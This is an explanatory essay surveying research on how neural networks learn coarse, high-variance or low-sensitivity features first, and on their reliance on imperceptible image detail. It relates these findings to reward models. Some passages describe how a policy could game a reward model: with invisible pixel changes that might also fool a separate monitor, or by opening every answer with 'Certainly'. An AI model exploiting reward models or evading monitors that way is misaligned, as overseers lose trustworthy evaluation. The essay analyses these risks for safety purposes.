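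Early stopping also protects less than the model suggests, because real networks start from random weights. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2021) shows that early in training each weight is a blend of its random starting value and its best value, and that the random part fades slowest in the low-variance directions. A fine weight that began at −0.05 would still be about −0.04 after 1,000 steps. If training stops early, the network can keep an accidental sensitivity to fine detail, possibly with the wrong sign.

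The factor of 10,000 belongs to this simple model. If the 1/√λ rule that Karkada and colleagues observed in networks with changing features carried over to these numbers, the fine feature would take only 100 times as long as the coarse one. (Both features enter as polynomials of degree one, so only their variances matter here.)

The optimiser also matters. One analysis of an idealised version of Muon assumes several outputs, each tied to its own direction in the data. Every weight then grows at the same pace until it reaches its final value, so the fine weight would need only 12.5 times as long as the coarse one, because it has 12.5 times as far to go. In a one-layer model with a single score, idealised Muon reduces to gradient descent with steps of fixed length, and the gap in training time is large again.

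### What trained networks learn first

Hacohen and Weinshall separated the effect of variance from that of spectral bias by training deep linear networks, which stack several layers but can compute only weighted sums of the pixels. All the functions that such a network can represent are equally smooth, so spectral bias cannot favor one over another. The networks still learned the high-variance directions of the images first. In natural images, these directions correspond closely to low spatial frequencies. When the researchers rescaled the images so that all directions had equal variance, the networks no longer learned them in this order. The best weights were often larger in low-variance directions, as the two-feature model predicts.

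For ordinary convolutional classifiers, the evidence is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Hacohen and Weinshall trained 100 networks and measured their accuracy during training on images reduced to their highest-variance directions. With 1 or 10 directions, accuracy peaked after a few passes through the training data and then fell. With 100 or 1,000, it kept rising, which suggests that the networks came to use fainter directions as training continued. They also found that many of the very lowest-variance directions hardly changed during training. Long training is predicted to bring in fine features, but the faintest ones may therefore require more training than anyone does.

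Fridovich-Keil and colleagues varied spatial frequency while holding function frequency fixed. In this version of their label-noise method, the wave depended on how strongly each photograph matched a striped pattern, and they repeated the training with broader and finer stripes. All six of their CIFAR-10 networks learned the wave most readily when the stripes were broad. Broad stripes correspond to low but nonzero image frequencies, which are common in natural images.

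They offered three possible causes and did not choose between them. The first is the density of the data. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) examines how density affects learning speed. The second is that fine patterns in photographs are weak, which is the effect in the two-feature model. Photographs differ so little along a fine pattern that a wave of fixed frequency would barely change from one photograph to the next, leaving the network little to fit. The third is the convolutional design, which might favour broad patterns whatever the data.

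An experiment that altered the training data helps decide between them. In *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) tracked which spatial frequencies most influenced the loss as a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The most influential frequencies moved from low to high within about 20 passes through the data and stayed high for the remaining 180 or so. They then made two copies of the dataset with extra high-frequency power, one in which the added detail differed by class and one in which it had little to do with class. With both copies, the frequencies that most influenced the loss early in training changed in line with the images' new spectrum. The network design was the same, so the data must account for at least part of the usual order from low to high.

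Networks trained on the two copies differed in what they ended up using. Lin and colleagues removed the low frequencies from the test images and measured how well each network classified what remained. At one cutoff, the network trained on class-related detail reached 68.2% accuracy, compared with 27.2% for a network trained on the original images, 15.5% for the one whose added detail was mostly uninformative, and 10% for guessing. In the two-feature model's terms, variance determined when the networks started using fine detail, and correlation with the label determined whether they came to rely on it.

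Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, has an effect similar to early stopping. In the two-feature model, a penalty of w²/2 on each weight (with squared error also halved) leaves the coarse weight at 0.079 and cuts the fine one from 1 to 0.01. Lu measured a comparable effect in the first layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, where the high-frequency energy of the filters grew during training to 5.5 times its starting value without weight decay, but only to 2.4 times with strong weight decay. This measure compares high-frequency energy only with its own starting value, so growth in all the weights would also raise it.

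A feature that is weak in the data can also be easy for people to see. In one experiment in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, each handwritten digit appeared in its usual colour 99% of the time. Colour dominated the variance of the images, and the shape of the digit lay in weaker directions. Networks trained with two simpler optimisers were slow to improve on digits in the wrong colour. They learned shape late, even though it was the feature that mattered and anyone can see it.

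The theory therefore predicts the order in which a network learns, but only once the data are known. The network learns functions of high-variance features first and, when variance is equal, learns smoother functions earlier. The theory gives no reason to expect that a reward model will ignore fine detail. For example, if people tend to prefer sharper pictures, some pixel-level statistics will correlate with their choices, and a reward model trained on those choices for long enough can learn to use them.

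## Do image models rely on detail that people cannot see?

Image classifiers rely on detail that people cannot see, though how much depends on the data, the architecture and the training method. The experiments that established this date from 2019 and mostly used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them together, rely less on the finest detail but still respond to patterns that people ignore. Almost all of this evidence comes from classifiers, so applying it to reward models is an extrapolation.

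### Enough information in the invisible part

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, removed everything except the finest detail from the photographs in ImageNet. The filtered images look almost blank, and the researchers had to amplify them to show them in print. Networks trained and tested on these images still reached about 50% accuracy. Guessing among the 1,000 classes gives 0.1%, and a network of the same design trained normally gets 76%. When the researchers kept only the broadest patterns, which reduced each photograph to a few blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%.

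The part of a photograph that people cannot see contains a lot of information about its subject, but an ordinary network may not use it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split test images into a coarse part and a fine part and gave each part to a normally trained classifier. In eight examples, the network recognised both the original and the fine part but mislabelled the coarse part, which looks almost the same as the original to a person. The researchers chose these eight as illustrations, so the examples show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

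The same team's averages are much less dramatic. Networks trained only on coarse parts scored between 62% and 77% on ordinary test images, depending on the cutoff. Networks trained only on fine parts scored between 9% and 20%, where guessing gives 10%. The 50% on ImageNet came from a different kind of test, in which Yin and colleagues filtered the test images too. Wang, Wu and colleagues left the coarse patterns in. A network trained without coarse patterns hasn't learned to ignore them, and they are by far the strongest waves in a photograph.

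An object detector gives a better idea of normal use, because it was trained on complete images. On 5,000 test photographs, its mean average precision was 35.6% with the complete image, 27.5% with only the coarse parts and 10.7% with only the fine parts. Some of the drop from removing fine detail is unsurprising, since small objects blur and people would miss them too. But in 1,684 of the photographs, the detector recognised at least one object better without the fine detail, for no reason that a person could see.

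### Useful features that a tiny change can reverse

The best evidence that networks learn imperceptible features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For a label y that is either +1 or −1, the feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an adversary has made the worst small change δ to every image:

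average of [ smallest value of y × f(x + δ) over the allowed changes δ ] > 0

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. The two-feature model from the previous section shows how. Suppose the adversary can change either feature by up to 0.2 in its original units. The coarse feature has a standard deviation of 10, so the change becomes 0.02 after rescaling, and the feature's usefulness drops from 0.80 to 0.78. The fine feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the same change becomes 2, and the feature's usefulness drops from 0.10 to −1.90, which means it now points to the wrong label.

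To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else was informative. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, picked another class at random, such as cat, and changed the image slightly so that a standard classifier classified it as a cat. Then they labelled the picture "cat". To a person, the photographs in this dataset look almost untouched and have the wrong labels. A new network trained from scratch on this dataset then classified unaltered photographs with their true labels.

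| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the harder test. Every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "ship", so a dog's visible shape reliably goes with the label "cat". A network that learned from shapes would call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The trained network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible changes.

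Some of the 63.3% accuracy may come from robust features. A follow-up by Gabriel Goh, which Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that the tiny changes also carry a little robust information about the new class, enough to produce a small amount of accuracy. This is a weaker explanation for the last row, where the visible features mostly point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful, so non-robust features explain many adversarial examples but not all.

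The experiment also did not directly test spatial frequency. Its features count as non-robust because a small change reverses them, whatever their shape. Yin and colleagues thought these features probably overlap with the invisible fine detail in their own filtered images, but did not test this.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original classifier. Networks that learn from similar data seem to pick up similar non-robust features. If that holds for reward models, a policy that exploits one of them could also fool a separately trained monitor that it had never encountered.

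### Mapping the sensitive frequencies

Yin and colleagues also measured which spatial frequencies disturb a network by adding a single wave to each test image, recording the error rate, and repeating this for every frequency the image could hold. A normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The waves were strong enough to see (spread over a whole image, they averaged at least 7% of the brightness range), so the network's sensitivity to a frequency does not mean that a person would miss it.

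Two training methods made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and more sensitive to the very lowest. One adds random noise to the training images, and the other, adversarial training, adds the most damaging small changes that a search can find. The shift in sensitivity is reflected in accuracy on images with everyday kinds of damage. Training with noise raised accuracy on images with stray black and white pixels from 54% to 83%, but lowered it on foggy images from 90% to 72%.

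Frequency doesn't fully explain these trade-offs. If it did, training a network on artificial noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency should have helped it cope with fog. Instead, the training reduced its accuracy in the thickest fog from 74% to 46%.

Many people assumed at the time that adversarial changes are concentrated in high frequencies, and some proposed JPEG compression as a defence because it discards fine detail. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on a normally trained network spread their energy about evenly over all frequencies. That is a lot of high-frequency energy compared with a photograph, but much of the energy is still at lower frequencies. An attacker who can't use fine detail can look for coarser patterns that cause errors, and the map suggests that these are easy to find. Attacks on an adversarially trained network were already mostly low-frequency.

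*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) calculates a network's sensitivity to each frequency instead of testing it with added waves. It takes the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels and splits that gradient into frequencies. Each network examined was consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depended on its dataset, training method and architecture.

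### People and networks under the same noise

Unlike the experiments above, *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) measured which frequencies people use to recognize images. It used critical-band masking, a method from the study of hearing. The observer was probably using information in a frequency band if noise in that band ruins recognition, and could do without it if the noise makes no difference.

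The researchers turned 1,100 ImageNet photographs grey and cut their contrast to 20%. They then added noise at four strengths, each time in one of seven frequency bands, with the top of each band at twice the frequency of the bottom. Fourteen people, with no time limit, and 76 trained networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%, and they fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. The width of the curve gives the range of frequencies that the person or network depends on, which vision scientists call a channel.

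The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, about the same as earlier studies had found for letters and striped patterns. Shao and colleagues later described it as running from 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' channels were between 2.30 and 5.98 octaves wide. Subramanian and colleagues summarise this as two to four times the human width, though their widest network is nearly six times as wide. Each octave is a doubling of frequency, so the highest frequency in the human channel is twice the lowest, while the ratio is about 5 for the narrowest network and about 63 for the widest.

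The narrowest channel belonged to a vision transformer and the widest to an adversarially trained convolutional network. Adversarial training directly caused some of the widening. In a series of networks that differed only in how much adversarial training they had received, more adversarial training made a network harder to attack and generally widened its channel, although the most heavily trained network did not have the widest channel. This is compatible with the finding that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to high frequencies if the channel mostly grows at its low end, where Yin and colleagues also saw adversarially trained networks get worse. Subramanian and colleagues note that the networks' channels centre on low frequencies.

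A wide channel therefore includes frequencies on both sides of the ones people use. Some of these patterns are too fine for people to rely on, and others are so broad that people see but ignore them. The method also has a weakness when it is used on networks. People have a lifetime of practice with poor visibility, but most of these networks had never been exposed to band-limited noise, so it could have caused errors even in bands they hardly use on clean images.

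### Shortcuts made of a few frequencies

A network can also depend on a small set of frequencies for one class and a different set for another. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) call such sets frequency shortcuts in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*. They began with artificial datasets of four classes, in which one class contained only waves from a single frequency band. Networks learned that class first in every dataset, even when its band was the highest. This agrees with the theory in the previous section that the order of learning follows from the data.

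The researchers removed one frequency at a time from real photographs in ten classes and measured how much the network's loss on each class rose. They then filtered all the test images to keep only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for a given class. With the zebra frequencies, a small convolutional network still recognised 80% of the zebras, but it also called 12% of the other pictures zebras, up from 0.2% on complete images. With the container-ship frequencies, it recognised 54% of the ships and mistook 19% of the other pictures for ships. For six of the ten classes, it recognised 14% or fewer of the class's images, so most classes had no small set of frequencies that served as a shortcut.

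The network used stripes as a shortcut for recognizing zebras. It was more than 99% confident that a person in zebra-print clothes was a zebra. The researchers also tested it on drawings, toys and sculptures of things related to its ten classes, using horses in place of zebras. It classified only 3% of the horses as zebras, while the average rate of matching classifications across all ten classes was 37%. Anyone can see stripes, so they are a legible but unnoticed feature. The shortcut becomes a problem because nobody knows that the network needs little else to identify a zebra.

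Attempts to remove one shortcut often created another. A larger convolutional network depended less on the zebra frequencies but acquired a shortcut for airliners. Training on pictures with scrambled textures, which is meant to teach shape, removed the zebra shortcut but created one for Siamese cats. When shown images containing only the Siamese cat frequencies, that network recognised 98% of the cats but also labelled 55% of the other images as Siamese cats. A separately trained vision transformer recognised 82% of the cats from the same small set of frequencies.

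### Why small filters favour fine detail

The previous section traced networks' use of fine detail to the data. *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024) adds an architectural cause.

A convolutional layer slides one small filter, often only three pixels wide, over the whole image. A filter has to be about as wide as a slow wave to respond to that wave and ignore all others. A filter three pixels wide therefore responds to a broad range of frequencies, including very high ones. This is an instance of the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a pattern confined to a small space must spread over many frequencies. For networks without nonlinear units, Caro and colleagues prove that smaller filters put a larger share of the network's overall weight on high frequencies.

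For ordinary networks, the evidence is experimental rather than a proof. As the filters shrank, both the networks' sensitivity and the attacks against them moved to higher frequencies, and adding layers strengthened the effect. Small filters don't fully explain it, because the preference for high frequencies was weaker in networks that learned a separate small filter for each position instead of sliding one filter across the image. The pattern also differed on two simple datasets, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, where fine detail carries little useful information.

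In one experiment, every CIFAR-10 image contained a hidden signal that gave away its class but was too faint for people to see. When the signal was low-frequency, every type of linear network used it to reach 100% accuracy. When it was in the middle or high frequencies, how well a network could use it depended on the architecture. Accuracy changed by about 31% on average for convolutional networks with small filters, 13% for networks with separate filters, and 1.5% for networks with filters as large as the image.

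Among networks trained on ImageNet, attacks on convolutional networks had the most high-frequency energy, attacks on vision transformers had less, and attacks on transformers that cut the image into larger patches had the least. These networks were pretrained and may also have differed in their training, so the comparison is less controlled than the controlled experiments. But it gives a reason to doubt that results from the convolutional networks of 2019 apply as strongly to current models.

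### Does the reliance fade with scale?

The doubt came up in the discussion of *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong about whether adversarial examples are a lasting flaw of neural networks. The essay discusses a 2018 disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, expected networks to keep "weird squiggles", odd inputs on which they fail, however much computing power went into them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that classifying every slightly altered image correctly just takes a bigger network and more data than classifying most of them, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. The essay cautiously favours Christiano's view.

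One commenter argued that networks overemphasize high-frequency features and so have a different inductive bias from people. Another replied that this "was found to not be true at scale" and seemed specific to convolutional networks, citing the shape bias of ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. To measure shape bias, researchers show a network pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and count how often it classifies them by outline. ViT-22B did so 87% of the time. The figure for people was 96% in that discussion, while Subramanian and colleagues use 99%. Most of the networks they tested scored between 10% and 20%.

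The first commenter suspected that researchers had been tuning large models to do well on this test. The second answered that people had predicted the effect of scale long before anyone had the resources to test it. Neither could settle the question, because you can't separate the effect of size from that of data and training by looking at a single very large model.

Even if the gain in shape bias comes entirely from scale, shape bias is a poor measure of whether a network uses invisible detail. The textures in the test, such as elephant skin, are visible to people, and the test only shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. The two-feature model would follow the coarse feature in nearly every conflict and so look almost perfectly human, even though it puts much more weight on the fine feature. An optimiser that adjusts the fine detail without changing the outline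 never creates the conflict that the test measures. The commenter who defended scale conceded part of this point, saying that adversarial examples "definitely still exist" but would look less weird to people.

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested 283 networks, most of them convolutional networks or vision transformers. For each network and each of 1,000 images, they searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. They then compared where each change fell with maps of the parts of the image that people find important for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels.

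More accurate networks took larger changes to fool (a rank correlation of 0.70). The most accurate one, a giant vision transformer, tolerated changes about as large as adversarially trained networks did. The optimists are right on this point, since larger changes are easier to see. But the changes that fooled more accurate networks also coincided less with the parts of the image that people look at (a correlation of −0.53). For the giant transformer, which was right on 89.6% of ImageNet images, attacks tended to change other parts of the image, with an average correlation of −0.15. For a convolutional network with 79.0% accuracy, the average correlation was 0.38.

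*Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 follow-up by Feng, Linsley and colleagues, found the same trade-off. It also reports that both measures improve with adversarial training and with a method that teaches networks to attend to the same parts of an image as people do.

These studies recorded where the changes fell but not how fine they were, so they can't show whether reliance on high frequencies fades. They do suggest that the problem changes as classifiers improve. An exploit of an old convolutional network could be undetectable even side by side with the original, while an exploit of a strong vision transformer is more likely to be visible to a careful viewer, but in a part of the picture where few would look.

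### Frequency reliance and robustness come apart

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, found that steering a network towards the frequencies that people use mostly fails to make it harder to fool. This steering should have helped if fine detail were the root of the weakness.

Shao and colleagues studied convolutional networks that had been trained to match their internal activity to brain scans of people looking at pictures. Earlier work had shown that such networks resist attacks better, especially when the scans come from the later stages of the visual system. Shao and colleagues attacked each network and measured how the energy of the successful attacks was spread across frequencies. This should show which frequencies the network relies on, because an attack that can change an image only slightly should concentrate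 its changes where the network is most sensitive.

Across the brain-guided networks and their controls, reliance on the human channel correlated very strongly with robustness (rank correlation 0.98). The correlation was 0.87 for reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and −0.81 for reliance on the finest detail, from 56 to 112 cycles. On their own, these correlations would be strong evidence that human-like frequency use makes a network robust.

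The researchers then changed the frequencies directly by keeping one band intact in 30% or 50% of the training images and scrambling the positions of the waves in every other band. This destroys the shapes those waves form but keeps their strength. The networks shifted their reliance to the intact band. Those steered towards the human channel became easier to fool, especially with the stronger version of the training. Steering towards low frequencies helped a little at best, although it shifted the networks' reliance much further than guidance from brain scans had. Steering towards both bands at once, which came closest to the profile of the brain-guided networks, also lowered robustness. Scrambling only the human channel did less harm than scrambling only the lowest frequencies.

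So the correlation of 0.98 doesn't reflect a cause that engineers can use. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations. Any band contains many patterns that predict the label, some robust and some fragile, and restricting a network to that band doesn't determine which ones it uses.

Networks may still use fine detail despite this result. In every network in the first part of the study, guided or not, attacks put little energy into the lowest frequencies and more into the high ones. The study separates the frequency of the features a network uses from how easily a small change can reverse them. A reward model could rely on exactly the frequencies that people see and still be easy to exploit. Filtering out fine detail would remove the exploits that people are least able to notice but leave others in place.

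### From classifiers to reward models

Developers build many image reward models on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and the most widely used versions of CLIP process images with a vision transformer. Judging by results from image classifiers, such a reward model should rely less on pixel-level detail than the convolutional networks of 2019 did. Changing its score should also require a larger change to the image, and that change may well be in the background.

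Training on preferences could have the opposite effect, because fine detail may predict preferences better than it predicts object classes. Measuring sharpness does little to help a classifier, since a zebra has the same label in a sharp photograph and a soft one. But people choosing between two generated pictures often care about sharpness, smooth skin and clean edges, which all affect the statistics of fine detail. A network trained on their choices could therefore learn to rely on fine detail more than a classifier would.

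## What takes the place of frequency in text?

Text has no spatial frequency, because its symbols are not brightness levels on a grid. The nearest counterpart to function frequency is average sensitivity, which counts how many single-symbol changes would alter a network's output. On artificial tasks, transformers tend to learn functions with low sensitivity. Language models also learn simple statistics of text, such as how often each word occurs, before more complex ones. Neither finding comes from reward models, but they suggest that reward models learn tone, length and formatting early, and do badly where a single symbol decides whether an answer is right.

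### A Fourier expansion for bits

Theorists usually study strings of n bits in place of text, and write each bit as +1 or −1. Any function of the string is then a sum of products of bits:

f(x) = Σ c_S × (product of the bits in S), summed over all subsets S of the n positions

This is the function's Fourier expansion. Each product takes the place of a wave, and the coefficient c_S gives its strength. The number of bits in a product is its degree, which corresponds to frequency. A product changes sign when any one of its bits flips, so a product of 50 bits is sensitive to flips in 50 places, compared with one place for a product of one bit.

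To find the average sensitivity of a function with outputs +1 and −1, take every possible string, count the positions where flipping the bit would change the output, and average the counts. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use a standard identity that connects this count to the Fourier expansion:

average sensitivity = Σ c_S² × (number of bits in S)

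For such a function the squared coefficients add up to 1, so the average sensitivity is the average degree of the terms, weighted by their squared coefficients. For example, the majority vote of three bits equals (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. Its four terms have equal weight and degrees 1, 1, 1 and 3, which average 1.5. Counting directly gives the same average, because six of the eight strings split two to one and each of those has two bits whose flip would change the result, which makes 12/8 = 1.5.

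Three functions of 101 bits show how far sensitivity can vary.

| Function | Fourier expansion | Average sensitivity | Chance of the same output if each bit flips with probability 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | One product of degree 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Majority | Many products, mostly of low degree | 8.0 | About 86% |
| Parity | One product of degree 101 | 101 | 50% |

The first function depends only on the first position, so its sensitivity is 1 at any length. A single flip changes the majority only if the vote is 51 to 50. About 16% of strings are that close, and in each of them flipping any of the 51 bits on the winning side changes the result, so the average sensitivity is 8.0. For long strings of length n, the average is about 0.8 × √n. Every flip reverses parity, so its sensitivity is n, the highest possible.

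A score that averages the bits is less sensitive than any of these, because each flip moves it only slightly. Under a version of the measure for real-valued outputs, its sensitivity is 1/n, or about 0.01 here.

The same expansion works on real text if each bit records whether a word is present or masked. *SPEX* (2025), a method for explaining language models' outputs, uses this expansion and finds that most coefficients are close to zero and that the large ones belong to small sets of words. *ProxySPEX* (2025) relies on the same property to explain outputs with fewer runs of the model. But masking a word is different from replacing it with its opposite, so this result doesn't show how a model responds to a reversed sign.

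### The evidence from artificial tasks

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, first measured the sensitivity of untrained networks, meaning how often flipping one input bit changes the output. A function chosen at random from all functions on bits changes its output on half of all flips. Transformers with random weights changed theirs far less often, and less often than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one symbol at a time. The researchers then trained both types on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Sensitivity rose in both during training, but when they fitted every label, the transformers were still much less sensitive than the LSTMs.

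The difference affected what the networks could learn. Given 30,000 examples, transformers struggled to learn the parity of 40 bits, while LSTMs learned it easily. When the answer was the parity of just four of the 40 bits, transformers learned the rule even with up to 20% of the training labels wrong, but the LSTMs memorised their examples and did little better than chance on new ones.

The same study contains a negative result that matters more for reward models. On two collections of film reviews labelled by sentiment, sensitivity again rose during training, so the models still learned less sensitive functions first. But unlike on bits, transformers did not consistently settle on less sensitive functions by the end.

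Hahn and Rofin explain why sensitive functions are hard for transformers to learn. A transformer combines information from different positions by attention, which takes a weighted average over the text. In a long text, one symbol usually contributes little to that average, so the network has to amplify tiny differences to let any one of n bits reverse the answer. It can do this through layer normalisation, which divides a layer's activity by its own spread. When the spread is very small, this division makes small differences large. But a slight change in the weights usually spoils the amplification.

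They turned this into a theorem about how much the output changes, on average, when all the weights shift by a tiny random amount. For long inputs and wide networks with outputs of +1 and −1, the mean squared change is at least about

average sensitivity / n

This lower limit is 1 for parity, however small the shift, and approaches zero for majority and for the first bit. A transformer that computes parity is therefore an isolated point in weight space, which training is unlikely to reach. Rahaman and colleagues found that fast waves are similarly fragile, and Hahn and Rofin describe the low-sensitivity bias as an analogue of spectral bias.

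Their experiments agreed with the theorem on strings of 4 to 30 bits. As the strings got longer, networks that computed parity became more fragile, while networks that computed the other functions stayed far more stable. In another experiment, a transformer was trained on a random function's values for 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings and had to predict the rest. The function it learned was less sensitive than the true one, and became even less sensitive when there were fewer training examples.

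The theorem has important limits. It applies to very long inputs, and to encoders, in which every position can draw on the whole text. It also describes the weights that solve a task and not the path that training takes. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, provide a broader check with transformers of the kind used in chatbots, where each position draws only on earlier ones. They compared seven theories of what transformers can do. The sensitivity theory applied to nine of their tasks and was right about six. As it predicts, the networks learned majority and failed on parity. Even with 65,536 training examples of only eight bits, accuracy on the training examples themselves stayed between 50% and 59%, so the obstacle was in learning and not in generalising. (The length at which transformers fail depends on the set-up, since those of Bhattamishra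 and colleagues learned parity on up to 20 bits.)

In all three misses, the networks failed on a task that the theory gave no reason to think would be hard. One task was binary addition, and the other two required looking up several items in a list and combining them. High sensitivity is therefore a warning sign, but low sensitivity doesn't guarantee that a transformer will learn a task.

Large pretrained models fitted the theory less well. Without written reasoning, none of the five that Altabaa and colleagues tested could solve parity or even majority at 128 bits. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that length. Hahn and Rofin's account explains why writing out steps helps. A model that writes down the parity so far after each bit needs only that record and the next bit to continue, so no single step is very sensitive.

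### What the average leaves out

A few tokens can be very influential even when average sensitivity is low. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) measured how strongly each of 256 tokens influenced the output of the language models GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa. Between five and ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, and so at least half of it together. The first and last tokens were the most influential. A classical theorem uses average sensitivity to limit how many inputs can be highly influential, but the limit it gave here was 1,024, four times the number of tokens.

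Haris and colleagues also object that average sensitivity belongs to bits and extends awkwardly to the continuous numbers inside a network. They propose noise stability instead, which measures how well a function's outputs agree before and after noise reaches every input at once. In the Fourier expansion it equals

Σ c_S² × ρ^(number of bits in S)

where ρ is the correlation between the original and noisy inputs. High-degree terms shrink fastest as ρ falls below 1. The last column of the table above is the version for bits, with ρ = 0.9. For four language models, noise stability gave an upper limit on the weight of high-degree terms that was 2 to 10 times lower than the limit from average sensitivity. This supports the view that these models' outputs depend mostly on low-degree terms, and it does so with a better measure.

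A model can have low average sensitivity and high noise stability and still be vulnerable to a change in one word. For example, a reward model that gave a high score to any answer beginning with "Certainly" would compute something like the first-bit function, so it would have both properties. A policy could exploit it by starting every answer with that word. The low-sensitivity bias makes it hard for a transformer to depend on many symbols jointly, but doesn't prevent it from depending heavily on one.

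In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) look at the whole distribution of sensitivity across strings. They prove that if the input is long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some strings on which no single flip changes the output. For majority, 84% of 101-bit strings are like this. Parity and the first-bit function have no such strings, so a transformer with random weights almost surely computes neither on long enough inputs, even though the first-bit function's average sensitivity is only 1. In their experiments, however, transformers reliably learned the first-bit function at moderate lengths, so the theorem may have little bearing on texts of ordinary length.

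### Noise makes the simple rule look right

Errors in the training inputs can strengthen the preference for simple functions. Suppose the correct label is "yes" only if two bits are both 1, but each bit in the training data had a 30% chance of being flipped after labelling. A string that reads 11 was originally 11 only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so the most accurate rule for the noisy data always answers "no". That rule has zero sensitivity, and it gives the wrong answer when a clean string is 11.

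In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this effect with 3,200 random functions, each depending on five to eight bits. Transformers trained on noisy strings typically reached nearly the best possible accuracy on other noisy strings without learning the true function. The best rule for the noisy data was usually less sensitive than the true one, so part of the failure came from the data and would affect any learner that was accurate on noisy strings.

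To isolate the transformers' own bias, the researchers built a target function that a simpler function could match almost exactly in accuracy on noisy data. The transformers learned the simpler function. When the researchers added a training penalty for low sensitivity, the transformers could learn the target function, but only if the penalty was about the right strength. Transformers also learned sparse parities and majorities of an odd number of bits from noisy strings, because for those functions the true rule is also the best rule for noisy data.

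These experiments used heavy noise that affected each bit independently, unlike typing errors or muddled sentences. If the effect extends to text, the usual test of a reward model, accuracy on held-out comparisons, would not expose it, because those comparisons contain the same kind of noise.

### Single words before word pairs

The order in which networks learn from real text is easier to observe. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope et al., 2024) tested the idea that networks first use averages, then relations between two inputs, and later relations among three or more. For text, these statistics are counts of single tokens, pairs, triples and so on. The paper proved that these counts match the statistical moments (means, covariances and their higher-order equivalents) of text written as numbers.

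They then generated two kinds of artificial text, one with the correct token frequencies but no other structure, and one with the correct frequencies of neighbouring token pairs. They measured how well the Pythia language models (14 million to 12 billion weights) predicted each kind at different points in training. Predictions of the single-token text reached an early peak before predictions of the pair text did. Both peaks came between roughly 64 and 256 training steps, and predictions then got worse until about step 1,000 as the models came to rely on richer structure. Larger models later improved again, apparently because they had learned to pick up the pattern of a text while reading it.

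Two other studies found that training starts the same way. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), models' predictions first approached single-word frequencies, then word-pair frequencies, before becoming more nuanced. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) report in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* that after a few hundred updates, models' predictions reflect little more than how frequent each word is. When they built those frequencies into a translation model from the start, it learned more efficiently and performed better in the end.

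This order resembles the low-sensitivity bias, since a score based on single-token counts has only degree-one terms and a score based on pairs adds degree-two terms. But the two differ because the order also depends on the data. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more study of training dynamics, suggests that networks may favour patterns that occur often, and that nature or data collection makes the simple patterns common. On that view, a reward model could learn a complex pattern early if its training comparisons contained enough examples of it.

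The language model inside a reward model usually passed the word-counting stage during pretraining. The new scoring layer still has to learn which of the model's internal features correlate with people's choices, and no study described here measured the order in which it learns them. Pretraining may also weaken the bias. According to *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021), models without much pretraining do reasonably well only on language tasks with low sensitivity, while pretrained representations let models learn tasks with higher sensitivity.

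### Common words are a separate matter

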